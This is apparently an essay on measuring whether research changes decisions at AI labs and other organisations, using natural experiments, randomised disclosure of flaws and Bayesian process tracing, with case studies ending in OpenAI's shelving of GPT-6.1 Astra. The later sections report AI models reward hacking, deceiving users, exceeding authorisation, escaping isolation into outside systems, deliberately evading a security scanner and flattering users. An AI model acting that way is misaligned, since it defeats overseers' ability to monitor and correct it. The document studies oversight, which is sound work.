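| | Attacks that succeed before | Attacks that succeed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed labs | 40% | 15% | −25 points |
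| Other labs | 36% | 26% | −10 points |

The estimated effect is −25 − (−10) = −15, a fall of 15 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at the informed labs would have estimated a fall of 25 points, and one who tested the four labs only at the end would have estimated 11.

The two groups can start from different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the disclosure. That assumption fails if the researchers disclosed only to the two labs they knew best, and those labs were friendly with researchers because they were already working hard on security.

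All these designs depend on measuring the right thing at the right time. In case A, where a paper brought a fix forward from 1 May to 1 March, a test in April would show a large difference between the lab and an identical one that had not seen the paper, but a test in June would show none. In case C, where a team dropped a training plan, measurements of the lab over time would show no change, because the lab carried on as before. Only a comparison with a lab that went ahead with the plan would show the effect.

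### A random invitation to Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The larger one involved 1,818 mayors attending a convention. The economists randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters, which make people more likely to pay their taxes on time. The other 937 got no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

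Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors came. Comparing them with everybody else would have been a mistake, because younger mayors and those with degrees were more likely to come, and they might have adopted the letters anyway. The economists compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and scaled up the result:

effect of attending = difference in adoption / difference in attendance

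Attending raised adoption by 10.3 percentage points, and the adoption rate in the uninvited group was 31.7 per cent. Since almost no uninvited mayors attended, the effect of attending implies that adoption was about 4 points higher among all invited mayors than among uninvited ones. The calculation assumes that an invitation has no effect on a mayor who stays away. This assumption was not quite true, because the economists later emailed absent mayors a link to a summary, though few clicked on it.

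The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 21. Even with more than 1,800 governments, the experiment could barely distinguish a one-third increase in adoption from no increase.

Other results make a real effect more likely. Finance officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, gave answers that implied almost the same effect. The session had no detectable effect on municipalities' use of electronic procurement, which the economists had asked about as a placebo. Beliefs about how well the letters work were about 20 per cent closer to the research findings more than a year later.

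But the experiment can't show that the evidence persuaded anyone. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that simply recommending the letters might have worked just as well. A third group that heard the recommendation without the research would have tested this. The researchers also picked a cheap, simple policy with little political risk, so the effect is probably larger than it would be for most research.

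None of the 14 mayoral and municipal characteristics tested clearly predicted who would respond. Only income inequality was significant at the 10 per cent level, and chance alone would produce one or two such results.

The smaller experiment directly measured conceptual use by testing whether research results changed officials' beliefs. They guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and could then bid for the results of a real study. Bids were in tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, and the average bid was worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimate roughly a third of the way towards it, and further if the study was large, although about a quarter of officials did not change their estimate.

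### What American cities did with their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied how officials respond to evidence from their own city. It followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to government. Each trial tested a small change to a letter, email or text message, such as a simpler demand for an unpaid traffic fine. City staff had helped design the messages and dealt with legal and political objections before the trial began. The economists spent a year contacting every department involved and found out what had happened in all 73 cases.

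The cities had adopted the new message in 20 cases, or 27 per cent.

| | Share of trials whose message the city adopted |
|---|---|
| Result of the trial | 25% if zero or negative; 25% if positive but not statistically significant; 30% if positive and significant |
| Size of the effect | 17% in the lowest third; 28% in the middle; 38% in the highest |
| City staff who worked on the trial | 19% if all had left; 33% if at least one remained |
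| Type of message | 12% if the city had not sent one before; 67% if the trial altered an existing message |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. The messages the cities dropped included two new ones that had improved results by more than 20 percentage points.

The trials did not randomly assign departments to existing or new messages, so the departments might have differed in other ways. The economists therefore compared trials within the same city and adjusted for the policy area, the seniority of staff and other features. The gap remained about 60 points. It was also nearly the same for online messages as for paper ones, so the cost of postage does not explain it. They concluded that the main cause was inertia. When a city already sends a letter, staff can change the wording and send it through the usual process. A new letter needs a new process, and after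 most of these trials no one set one up.

The adoption rates also provide a rough test of whether the findings mattered. Cities adopted messages almost as often after a trial that found no benefit as after one that found a clear benefit. Some of the 20 cities that adopted a message would probably have kept the new wording whatever the result, so a simple count of adoptions would overstate the findings' influence. This is uncertain because only 16 trials had a zero or negative result, and the true difference in adoption rates could be as large as 30 percentage points. Evidence seems to have mattered more once a city had decided to adopt something. In six cases a city adopted one of several messages it had tested, and in five of them it chose the most effective.

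Researchers, officials and specialists in such trials predicted beforehand that existing messages would have an advantage of only 11 points, but the actual advantage was 55. Informed people can evidently be quite wrong about why organisations adopt research.

Companies don't reliably act on evidence either. In earlier studies that DellaVigna and colleagues summarise, 14 per cent of Pakistani football makers adopted a more efficient production method, and a car rental firm that tested varying its prices by the age of the car at ten sites didn't continue the practice at any of them.

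These results fit Buck's suggestion that an AI lab adopts a technique when the pressure to do so exceeds the inconvenience. A lab should be much more likely to act on a paper that improves a test it already runs than on one that requires a new team. If an evaluator finds that labs adopted 60 per cent of one group's proposals and 10 per cent of another's, the first group may simply have proposed smaller changes.

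### Hormone therapy after July 2002

When a finding reaches everyone at once, an evaluator can only compare what happened before and after. In July 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, reported that a widely used hormone treatment for women after menopause caused significant harm and had no net benefit. Doctors had long prescribed hormones, believing they protected women's health.

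*National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004) tracked prescriptions from American pharmacies. Prescriptions rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999, stayed level until June 2002, and then fell month after month. At the mid-2003 rate, that year's total would be 57 million. Extending the flat trend of 1999 to 2002 gives a counterfactual of about 90 million, so the estimated fall is 33 million. Extending the steep rise of the late 1990s instead would give a counterfactual of 122 million and nearly double the estimated fall.

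The trial had tested Prempro, a combination of oestrogen and progestin. Between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro fell by 66 per cent, while those for Premarin, which contains oestrogen alone, fell by 33 per cent. A general loss of interest in hormones would not easily explain why prescriptions for the drug in the trial fell by twice as much.

Using Premarin as a comparison group would give an effect of 33 points, which is probably too low because the news also frightened women who were taking Premarin. The estimate also depends on which data are used. *Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap in hormone replacement therapy usage* cites surveys of doctor visits in which combined treatments fell by 44 per cent between 2001 and 2003 and oestrogen-only treatments fell by 35 per cent, a difference of only 9 points.

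Among white women in Marin County, California, use of combined hormone therapy was already falling before July 2002. *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates* reports a drop of 14 per cent between 1998, when an earlier trial reported bad news, and 2001, and a further drop of 57 per cent between 2002 and the study's survey in 2006 and 2007. If the earlier decline had continued at the same rate for four years, use would have fallen by about 18 per cent anyway.

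Drug companies also changed their behaviour. *Promotion and prescribing of hormone therapy after report of harm* (2004) found that prescriptions had fallen by 32 per cent within nine months of the announcement, and spending on promotion by 37 per cent. Advertising to the public stopped completely. Less promotion may itself have reduced prescriptions. The companies presumably cut their spending because of the trial, so an evaluator who wants to measure the trial's total effect should include any fall in prescriptions that the cuts caused, while one who wants to know how far the evidence itself persuaded doctors should try to exclude it.

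The longer the series, the harder it is to attribute a change to one event. IMS Menopause Live's *Long-term effects of the Women’s Health Initiative in the USA* (2012) reports that the share of women over 50 using hormones fell from 21.6 per cent in 2000 to 8.8 per cent in 2009. By then the database covered nearly three times as many women, and nobody could say with much confidence how hormone use would have changed over seven years under the old trend.

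The sharp early fall in hormone use was not entirely beneficial. According to a study summarised in the Australasian Menopause Society's *Misinterpretation of WHI results decreased use of hormones*, younger women with troublesome symptoms may have gone without treatment because of risks the trial had found in older women.

### The Gender Shades retest

The closest AI example began with an audit called Gender Shades. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify people in photographs as male or female. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The companies received the paper in December, and the public version named them in February 2018.

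For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier audit had not named. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
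| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Raji and Buolamwini report a "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error" for darker-skinned women. These figures are percentage points, calculated by subtracting the later error rate from the earlier one. IBM had the smallest reduction, but its error rate still fell by roughly half, from about 34.7 to 17.0 per cent. A relative reduction of 17.7 per cent would have left it at nearly 29 per cent.

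Some of the improvement could also have come before the three companies heard of the audit. They released new versions within seven months of receiving the paper, but the two tests were 15 months apart.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos lacks the May 2017 error rates that a difference-in-differences estimate would need. In August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37 per cent at Amazon and 22.50 per cent at Kairos. Amazon would have improved as much as IBM, without being named, if its rate had been 49 per cent in May 2017, and not at all if it had been 31 per cent. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot estimate how fast the unnamed companies were improving. They point out that those companies performed about as well in 2018 as the named ones had in 2017. One would expect this if all five had started from a similar position and only the named ones had acted,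 but the similar starting position is an assumption.

The two extra companies were also not chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after its promotion of face recognition to the police became public, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the audit. Because Kairos already knew about the findings, its results show at most how a company behaves when it knows about an audit that has not named and embarrassed it.

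Two of the companies, IBM and Microsoft, mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that it contributed to the improvement. The products also improved most for the people for whom the audit had found the most errors. The error rate for lighter-skinned men fell by 0.3 points at most, but they make a poor comparison group because the products already made hardly any errors on them.

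How much the public gained is less clear. The companies did not have the test photographs, but the published method would have let them build a similar test and tune their products to it. On its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97 per cent in the independent test. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent. A later American government study of 189 face recognition algorithms still found large racial differences in a separate task, checking whether two photographs show the same person.

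### Telling labs at different times

The August 2018 test provided the missing baseline for Amazon and Kairos. If someone had tested all five companies again a year later, they could have checked whether Amazon improved faster after it, too, received bad publicity. An evaluator could plan such a sequence for AI labs from the start, telling every lab about a finding but at different times and in random order. The labs not yet told would serve as the comparison group. A new law or a frightening incident that affected all labs equally would not change the difference between the groups.

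The main obstacle is that there are so few labs. Suppose researchers share a finding about a flaw with three of six labs first, chosen at random, and only those three fix it. If the finding made no difference and three labs were going to fix the flaw anyway, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that those were the three that heard first. With four labs, two of which hear first, the same coincidence would have a 1 in 6 chance. An experiment with so few labs can therefore provide convincing evidence only if the effect is extreme.

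Evaluators can partly solve this problem by randomising when each lab hears about a finding. Suppose a group has found 40 flaws that are all present in the models of the same four labs. For each flaw, it randomly picks two labs to tell immediately and two to tell after 30 days, giving 160 pairs of flaw and lab. If, by day 30, labs have fixed half of the flaws they were told about and a fifth of the others, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16 to 44. This calculation treats the fixes as independent, but a lab may fix several flaws with one update, so the true interval would be wider. The result would apply only to those four labs and to flaws of that kind.

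Labs already hear about some findings at different times, because researchers tell their collaborators first. An evaluator could compare the labs that heard earlier with those that heard later, without running an experiment. But labs that work with outside researchers are probably also quicker to act on their findings, which would bias the comparison. Measuring how quickly each lab responded to earlier flaws would show how serious this bias was.

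News of a flaw can also reach labs in the waiting group, because staff at different labs know each other, change jobs and read the same papers. If half the labs in that group hear about the flaw and respond as fully as the informed labs, a true effect of 30 points will look like 15. Private findings are easier to contain than published ones. A shorter delay leaves less time for leaks, but it also gives engineers less time to fix the flaw.

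### Testing the same behaviour in every version

When nobody can control how news of a paper spreads, an evaluator can build a time series by running the same test on each new model. This might produce three or four measurements a year, whereas prescription figures are monthly. Two measurements before a paper's publication are far too few to establish a trend. Evaluators would need to start testing well before they knew which papers would matter, and to test old models before labs withdrew them.

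A second behaviour in the same models can act as the comparison group. If a paper reports that models flatter their users, an evaluator could track flattery alongside a similar fault that nobody has written about. General improvements in training should reduce both, so a larger fall in flattery after the paper would suggest that the paper, or at least the attention it drew, contributed. The evaluator would have to choose the second behaviour in advance, because at least one of 20 candidates will usually make the paper look influential.

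The test questions have to stay private, or a lab may train on them. Evaluators should also run the test themselves, given what happened when IBM reported its own score. Even a well-kept series can only cover behaviour that outsiders can see in a released model, so it would miss a change in how a lab supervises models internally. Evaluators could also easily credit a paper with a change that was due to a product launch or a scandal in the same month.

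Randomizing individual staff instead of labs gives an experiment a larger sample. With a lab's permission, an evaluator could copy the Brazilian experiment on beliefs by asking a few hundred engineers to predict the result of a safety study, then showing the actual result to a random half of them. Some weeks later, the evaluator would ask all of them which training methods they considered risky. This would measure whether research changes the engineers' beliefs, though they might have little say in what the company does.

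### Withholding a safety finding

Telling some labs about a flaw later than others can improve the evaluator's estimate, but it may hurt other people. In case A, the flaw let through 100 successful attacks a day. If a lab takes equally long to fix a flaw whenever it hears about it, each lab told 30 days late allows another 3,000 attacks. No evaluator could justify that, and even a much shorter delay would be unjustifiable for a flaw that helped people make weapons. Randomised delays are defensible only for minor flaws, and only if the evaluator tells every lab immediately when someone starts to exploit one.

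The objection is weaker when researchers could not have reached everyone at once. The Brazilian economists' room held a limited number of people, and a small safety group may have time to brief only one lab a week. Choosing the order at random is then at least as fair as starting with friends, and nobody waits longer than necessary.

For serious findings, an evaluator could tell every lab on the same day and randomly choose which labs also get something extra, such as a visit from the researchers, working code for a fix, or a warning that the researchers will publish each lab's results by name. The comparison would show whether help or publicity makes labs act faster. It would not show the effect of the finding itself, because every lab would know about it.

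## Testing the causal story behind a single decision at an AI lab

Many of the most important decisions at a lab happen only once, so an evaluator has nothing to compare them with. Political scientists have the same problem with wars and treaties, and many use process tracing. The investigator writes down a causal account of one event, works out what evidence it should have left, looks for that evidence, and asks how likely each piece would have been if the account were false.

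### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, named the main tests in a 1997 handbook for students. In a hoop test, the investigator looks for something that would almost certainly exist if the account were true. If it is missing, the account is probably false. Finding it proves little, because it might well exist even if the account were false. In case C, where a team dropped a training plan because of a paper, one hoop test is whether the paper was public before the team changed its mind.

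In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for evidence that would rarely exist unless the account were true, such as a message in which the team's manager gives the paper as the reason for dropping the plan. The absence of such a message doesn't refute the account, because people settle many things in conversation.

Van Evera called a test "doubly decisive" if passing it confirms an explanation and failing it rules the explanation out, and a "straw in the wind" if neither result is strong evidence. Most public evidence about AI labs allows only straw-in-the-wind tests.

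Bayes' rule turns these ideas into arithmetic. Let *H* be the claim that the research was one of the causes of the decision, and *E* a trace that the investigator finds. Then

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / [*P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) + *P*(*E* | not *H*) × *P*(not *H*)]

Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.3 that the paper contributed, and then finds the manager's message. She thinks such a message would turn up half the time if the paper had mattered. If it hadn't, she would still expect one 5 per cent of the time, because managers sometimes add a respectable reason afterwards. Her new probability is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035), or about 0.81.

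Suppose she had checked the publication date instead. She expects 95 per cent of the papers that contribute to a decision to be public before it is made, and the other 5 per cent to reach labs as drafts. She expects 60 per cent of the papers that contribute nothing to be public by then. If this paper came out after the decision, her belief that it contributed falls to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.28), or about 0.05.

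| What she finds | Probability if the paper mattered | Probability if it did not | Belief, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message exists | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| No message | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| The paper was public in time | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| The paper came out too late | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Odds make it easier to combine several traces. A belief of 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7, and each trace multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two probabilities. The message multiplies them by 10 and the late publication divides them by 8, so an investigator who finds both ends up at 0.35, close to where she started. She should ask how both could be true. Perhaps a draft had circulated, or perhaps the manager wrote the message months later. The date on the message would help her tell which explanation is right.

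In Case B, the citation in the system card could be mistaken for a smoking gun because it fits the lab's decision. It is weak evidence, since Jaffe and colleagues' survey of inventors showed that a citation often reflects no use of the cited work. The hoop test is more useful here, and the account fails it because none of the leaders had read the paper when they decided.

The investigator also has to say exactly what she is testing. In case A, messages between engineers could make it nearly certain that the paper contributed to the fix, but they would not show how long the flaw would have lasted without the paper. For that, she would need the lab's testing schedule.

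### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody has measured how often managers at AI labs invent respectable reasons, so the 0.05 in the example is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The message would raise the investigator's belief to only 0.52 if the rate were 20 per cent, but to 0.96 if it were 1 per cent. The other inputs matter too, and a sceptic who started at 0.1 and kept the 0.05 guess would end at 0.53.

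The usual reply is that investigators make these guesses anyway. Someone who calls a message "strong evidence" has assumed that it would be rare without the research, but a reader can't tell how rare. If the investigator writes down her numbers, a critic can dispute one of them and recalculate. Some guesses also matter much less than others. Raising the probability of the message, given that the paper mattered, from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the result only from 0.81 to 0.87. The investigator should therefore spend most of her effort on working out how the trace could have arisen without the research.

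A calculation with invented inputs can look more scientific than it is. When Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman worked through a Chilean tax reform in this way in 2017, they had to estimate the probability of each piece of evidence under each rival explanation, which is laborious and leaves plenty of room for error. To check such estimates, several investigators could judge the same 20 decisions from public documents, and people who were present could then tell an auditor what happened. If the investigators were right about 80 per cent of the time when they were 80 per cent confident, their estimates would deserve some trust. Nobody has done this for AI labs.

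One mistake that is easier to avoid is counting the same trace twice. If a spokesperson credits a paper and three newspapers repeat the claim, there is still only one trace. Treating two of the reports as independent would multiply the odds by 100 instead of 10 and give a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.81.

The other mistake is to forget a rival explanation. At labs the usual rivals are incidents, regulation and commercial interest, and *P*(*E* | not *H*) is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a company's new policy contains a paragraph that matches a paper's advice. A law would produce such a paragraph half the time, and the other rivals 5 per cent of the time. If a law prompted 40 per cent of the policies that the paper did not affect, the average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.23. Using that average, an investigator would put the probability that the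 paper affected the policy at 0.48, whereas overlooking the law would lead her to use 0.05 and get 0.81.

An incident isn't a rival explanation if the incident and the research both contributed to the decision, for example when an incident prompts a lab to use a method from a three-year-old paper.

Labs also choose which traces of a decision the public sees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They want auditors to see governance records and interview staff, and they define four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and until they are, a lab's statements are most credible when they embarrass the lab.

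The four cases below have unusually good public records, so they can't be used to estimate how often labs act on research. They include one in which a lab had the research and did not use it, to avoid studying only successes. The probabilities are rough judgements that readers can replace with their own.

### Permission to cheat in Claude's training

AI models sometimes learn to cheat on their training tasks, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that a model which learned to cheat on the company's real coding tasks also became more willing to deceive people and sabotage their work. A one-line instruction during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic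 said it had begun using this technique, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Betley and colleagues, mostly outside the labs, find that training a model to write insecure code makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The effect disappears if users ask for the insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a class. |
| October 2025 | Two papers, both entitled *Inoculation Prompting*, test the technique. |
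| November 2025 | Anthropic reports its own experiments and its use of the technique. |

One of the October papers, by Wichers and colleagues, had Anthropic researchers among its authors. The other, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), came from a group outside the company, so it is the one to test. Anthropic adopted the same name and credited both papers. This is weak evidence that it used the outside paper, because researchers generally cite recent work on the same idea whether or not they learned anything from it, and the shared name suggests that the two October groups were already in contact. If Anthropic would have adopted the name and credited both papers 95 per cent of the time after using the outside paper and 70 per cent of the time otherwise, a prior probability of 0.3 that it used the paper rises only to 0.37.

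To pass the hoop test, the paper must have reached Anthropic before the company began using the technique. Anthropic disclosed the practice in November but didn't say when it had started. Large training experiments on production tasks take a while to set up and run, so the work was probably under way before October.

An auditor inside Anthropic could settle the date. The outside paper found that the instruction has to describe the bad behaviour. One that mentioned insecure code worked, while an irrelevant phrase and a similarly worded placebo did not. The auditor could therefore search old versions of the training instructions for sentences that give the model permission to take a particular shortcut. If the earliest one dated from the summer of 2025, the outside paper could have contributed only as a draft or through conversation.

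The February research has a much better claim. It appeared nine months before Anthropic's report and contained the central observation that the same bad behaviour does less damage to a model if the context makes it acceptable. Anthropic's title also borrows the phrase "emergent misalignment" from it. If a lab that had drawn on this research would use the phrase 90 per cent of the time, and one that had not would use it 20 per cent of the time, the phrase raises the probability that Anthropic drew on the research from 50 to 82 per cent.

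Commercial interest only partly explains Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting. Customers dislike coding assistants that fake their test results, so Anthropic had good business reasons to stop the cheating. But inoculation prompting doesn't stop it. In the experiments, the inoculated models cheated almost every time. A company that cared only about customers' complaints would have repaired the tasks or the grading. Developers give a model permission to cheat because they worry about what else it learns from cheating, and that worry comes from the research. They still have some commercial motive, since no company wants to sell a model that sabotages its users' code.

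So outside research on emergent misalignment very probably contributed to this training decision, but there is no proof that the outside October paper did. Anthropic might have reached the technique by itself, because its own researchers were working on it at the same time.

It is less certain than it was in 2025 that the decision made Claude safer. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt reminds them of their training. In one experiment, training had pushed models towards answering as Adolf Hitler. Inoculated models gave no such answers under ordinary conditions, but 90 per cent of their answers were in Hitler's persona when the researchers reused the inoculation prompt. Other misaligned answers fell from 11 to 2 per cent without a system prompt but rose to 13 per cent with some test prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*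 (2026) found a similar weakness in a version of the technique that uses an invented word as the signal. Even a sentence saying that the signal did not apply often triggered the bad behaviour. A lab that relied on tests without such prompts could overestimate how well the technique worked.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

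| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI begins its response to a breach in which a model, during an internal hacking test, escaped its isolation and got into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for hacking ability, and releases GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. |
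| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access. OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. |

There are two causal claims to test, and the evidence for them is very different. The first is that alignment tests contributed to the decision. The timing fits, because OpenAI had announced its stricter requirement almost six weeks earlier and so did not invent it to explain this cancellation. Jain's statement is also unflattering. A company that wanted to hide a disappointing product could blame the schedule, and would be unlikely to tell the public that its newest model deceives people. Suppose OpenAI would have given this explanation 80 per cent of the time if the tests mattered and 10 per cent of the time if they did not. Then a 50 per cent prior probability that the tests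 mattered rises to 89 per cent.

Commercial interest does not easily explain the cancellation, but it may have favored the same decision as safety did. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model handles without human help. Shelving it therefore had a commercial cost, though the delay mattered less because OpenAI had released three other models that month. The faults also made the model a worse product, since a business that gives an agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to exceed its instructions or misreport what it did.

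The incidents are harder to rule out as an explanation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of OpenAI's safety procedures, describes the one on 20 September. An agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of the network. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause that followed. The pause could have delayed an October launch, but it does not explain why OpenAI cited deception, so it probably made the leaders more cautious without being the whole reason for the cancellation.

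The second claim is that published evaluation research contributed to the tests the model failed. There is little public evidence about this. A shelved model may never get a system card, so outsiders have no list of tests or references to examine. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly said what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. He also called for a way to determine how the company makes such decisions.

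OpenAI reports that a model built to work for long periods deliberately got around a security scanner and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. The company paused the model's internal deployment and built what it calls "incident-derived evaluations". Other tests replay records of employees' coding sessions to see how a new model would behave, according to 日本時事新聞. A test of whether a model exceeds its authority could easily have come from these internal sources.

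Some evidence supports the other side. The card for GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, includes outsiders' tests for sabotage and deliberate underperformance. It would be odd if the next model in the series had been given none of these tests.

Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that published research contributed to the decision. She thinks OpenAI would describe incident-derived tests 60 per cent of the time if research had also contributed, and 80 per cent of the time if it had not. Finding that description lowers her probability to 0.43. She also thinks the earlier card would include outside tests 90 per cent of the time if research contributed to the later decision, and half the time if it didn't. Finding those tests raises her probability to 0.57, so the two traces together barely change her estimate. The tests very likely helped to stop the release, but nobody outside OpenAI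 can say which paper, if any, led to the results that mattered.

Asking an OpenAI employee which test the model failed and who designed it could change this. The assessors now working inside the company are well placed to ask, since OpenAI lists discussions with employees among the protocols for their visits.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in several dangerous industries have written them for decades. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed them for advanced AI in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They described four arguments a lab could make: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the AI is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* gave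 practical advice for companies and governments.

On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. It called the guidelines "an aspirational north star" and admitted that these safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, according to its account of how it manages risk from training to release, OpenAI had added safety cases to its procedures. It also required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

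OpenAI's April 2025 rules already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level, whether or not it planned to release the model, so this change was smaller than it sounds. It added a requirement for a written argument and applied that requirement to every frontier reinforcement learning run.

The 2024 papers pass the obvious hoop test because they came out about two years before the change, but so did many other papers, so passing counts for little. A better test would look for a trace that only these papers could have left. That is difficult because the papers drew on the same industries that the rival explanation credits. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) shows that both papers justified safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries. When OpenAI compares its guidelines with aviation and nuclear power, it could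 be following the papers or the industries. The comparison is about equally likely under either explanation, so it shouldn't change anyone's view of which is right.

| Trace | Probability if the 2024 papers contributed | Probability if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI compares its guidelines with aviation and nuclear power | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The passage that introduces safety cases credits other industries and names no AI paper | 0.7 | 0.95 |
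| The guidelines are not arranged around Clymer and colleagues' four arguments | 0.8 | 0.99 |

OpenAI organized its guidelines under technical safeguards, operational practice and incident investigation. If it had used the paper's four arguments instead, that would have been close to smoking-gun evidence that the paper influenced the guidelines. Their absence weakens the account only slightly, because a company can take an idea from a paper without using its headings.

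The starting belief should be fairly high, since people who write safety rules at a lab probably follow the research on safety rules. The three traces together lower it from 0.7 to 0.58. This slightly overstates the drop because the last two traces partly overlap. A writer who had borrowed the papers' structure would probably also have named them.

OpenAI names outside groups in some of its policies, as IBM and Microsoft did when they mentioned the Gender Shades audit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies among the influences on its approach. Without this acknowledgement, METR's claim to have shaped labs' policies would lack confirmation from a company that has such a policy. The evidence is still modest, because the same document credits international standards such as ISO 42001, and its purpose is to explain how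 OpenAI's practices fit the law.

Regulation is a serious rival explanation for the whole family of policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that twelve companies published safety frameworks after governments and companies met at the Seoul summit in 2024, and that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. The EU's code of practice asks developers to justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable, which is similar to asking for a safety case. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* had advised governments to encourage safety cases and to consider using them to check compliance. If officials took that advice, the research reached OpenAI through regulation, and an investigator who treated regulation as a rival explanation would underestimate the research's effect. To find out, she would have to conduct a second investigation into how the code was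 drafted.

OpenAI also has a stake in future rules. In September 2026, it said that it wanted Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements, backed Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, and promised to develop industry standards with other labs. A company that expects such requirements benefits from designing the paperwork first. This motive could explain why OpenAI published its guidelines, but it would apply equally if OpenAI had chosen another format.

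None of these explanations accounts well for the date. The October 2024 paper had been available for 23 months, and OpenAI had already described its compliance with the European and Californian rules in May. The guidelines appeared 12 weeks after the company began responding to the Hugging Face breach. They also concern training, and the breach had involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In August, OpenAI tightened its safeguards, partly because of the breach, and said that its largest planned training run was on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. A company in that position needs a way to decide when the evidence is good enough, such as a safety case.

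The most likely explanation is therefore that the incident determined when OpenAI acted and that earlier work on safety cases helped determine what it did. The AI papers probably contributed, though the odds are only slightly better than even. OpenAI might have done much the same without them, because it could have taken the idea directly from aviation.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Researchers had been publishing about sycophancy for more than two years.

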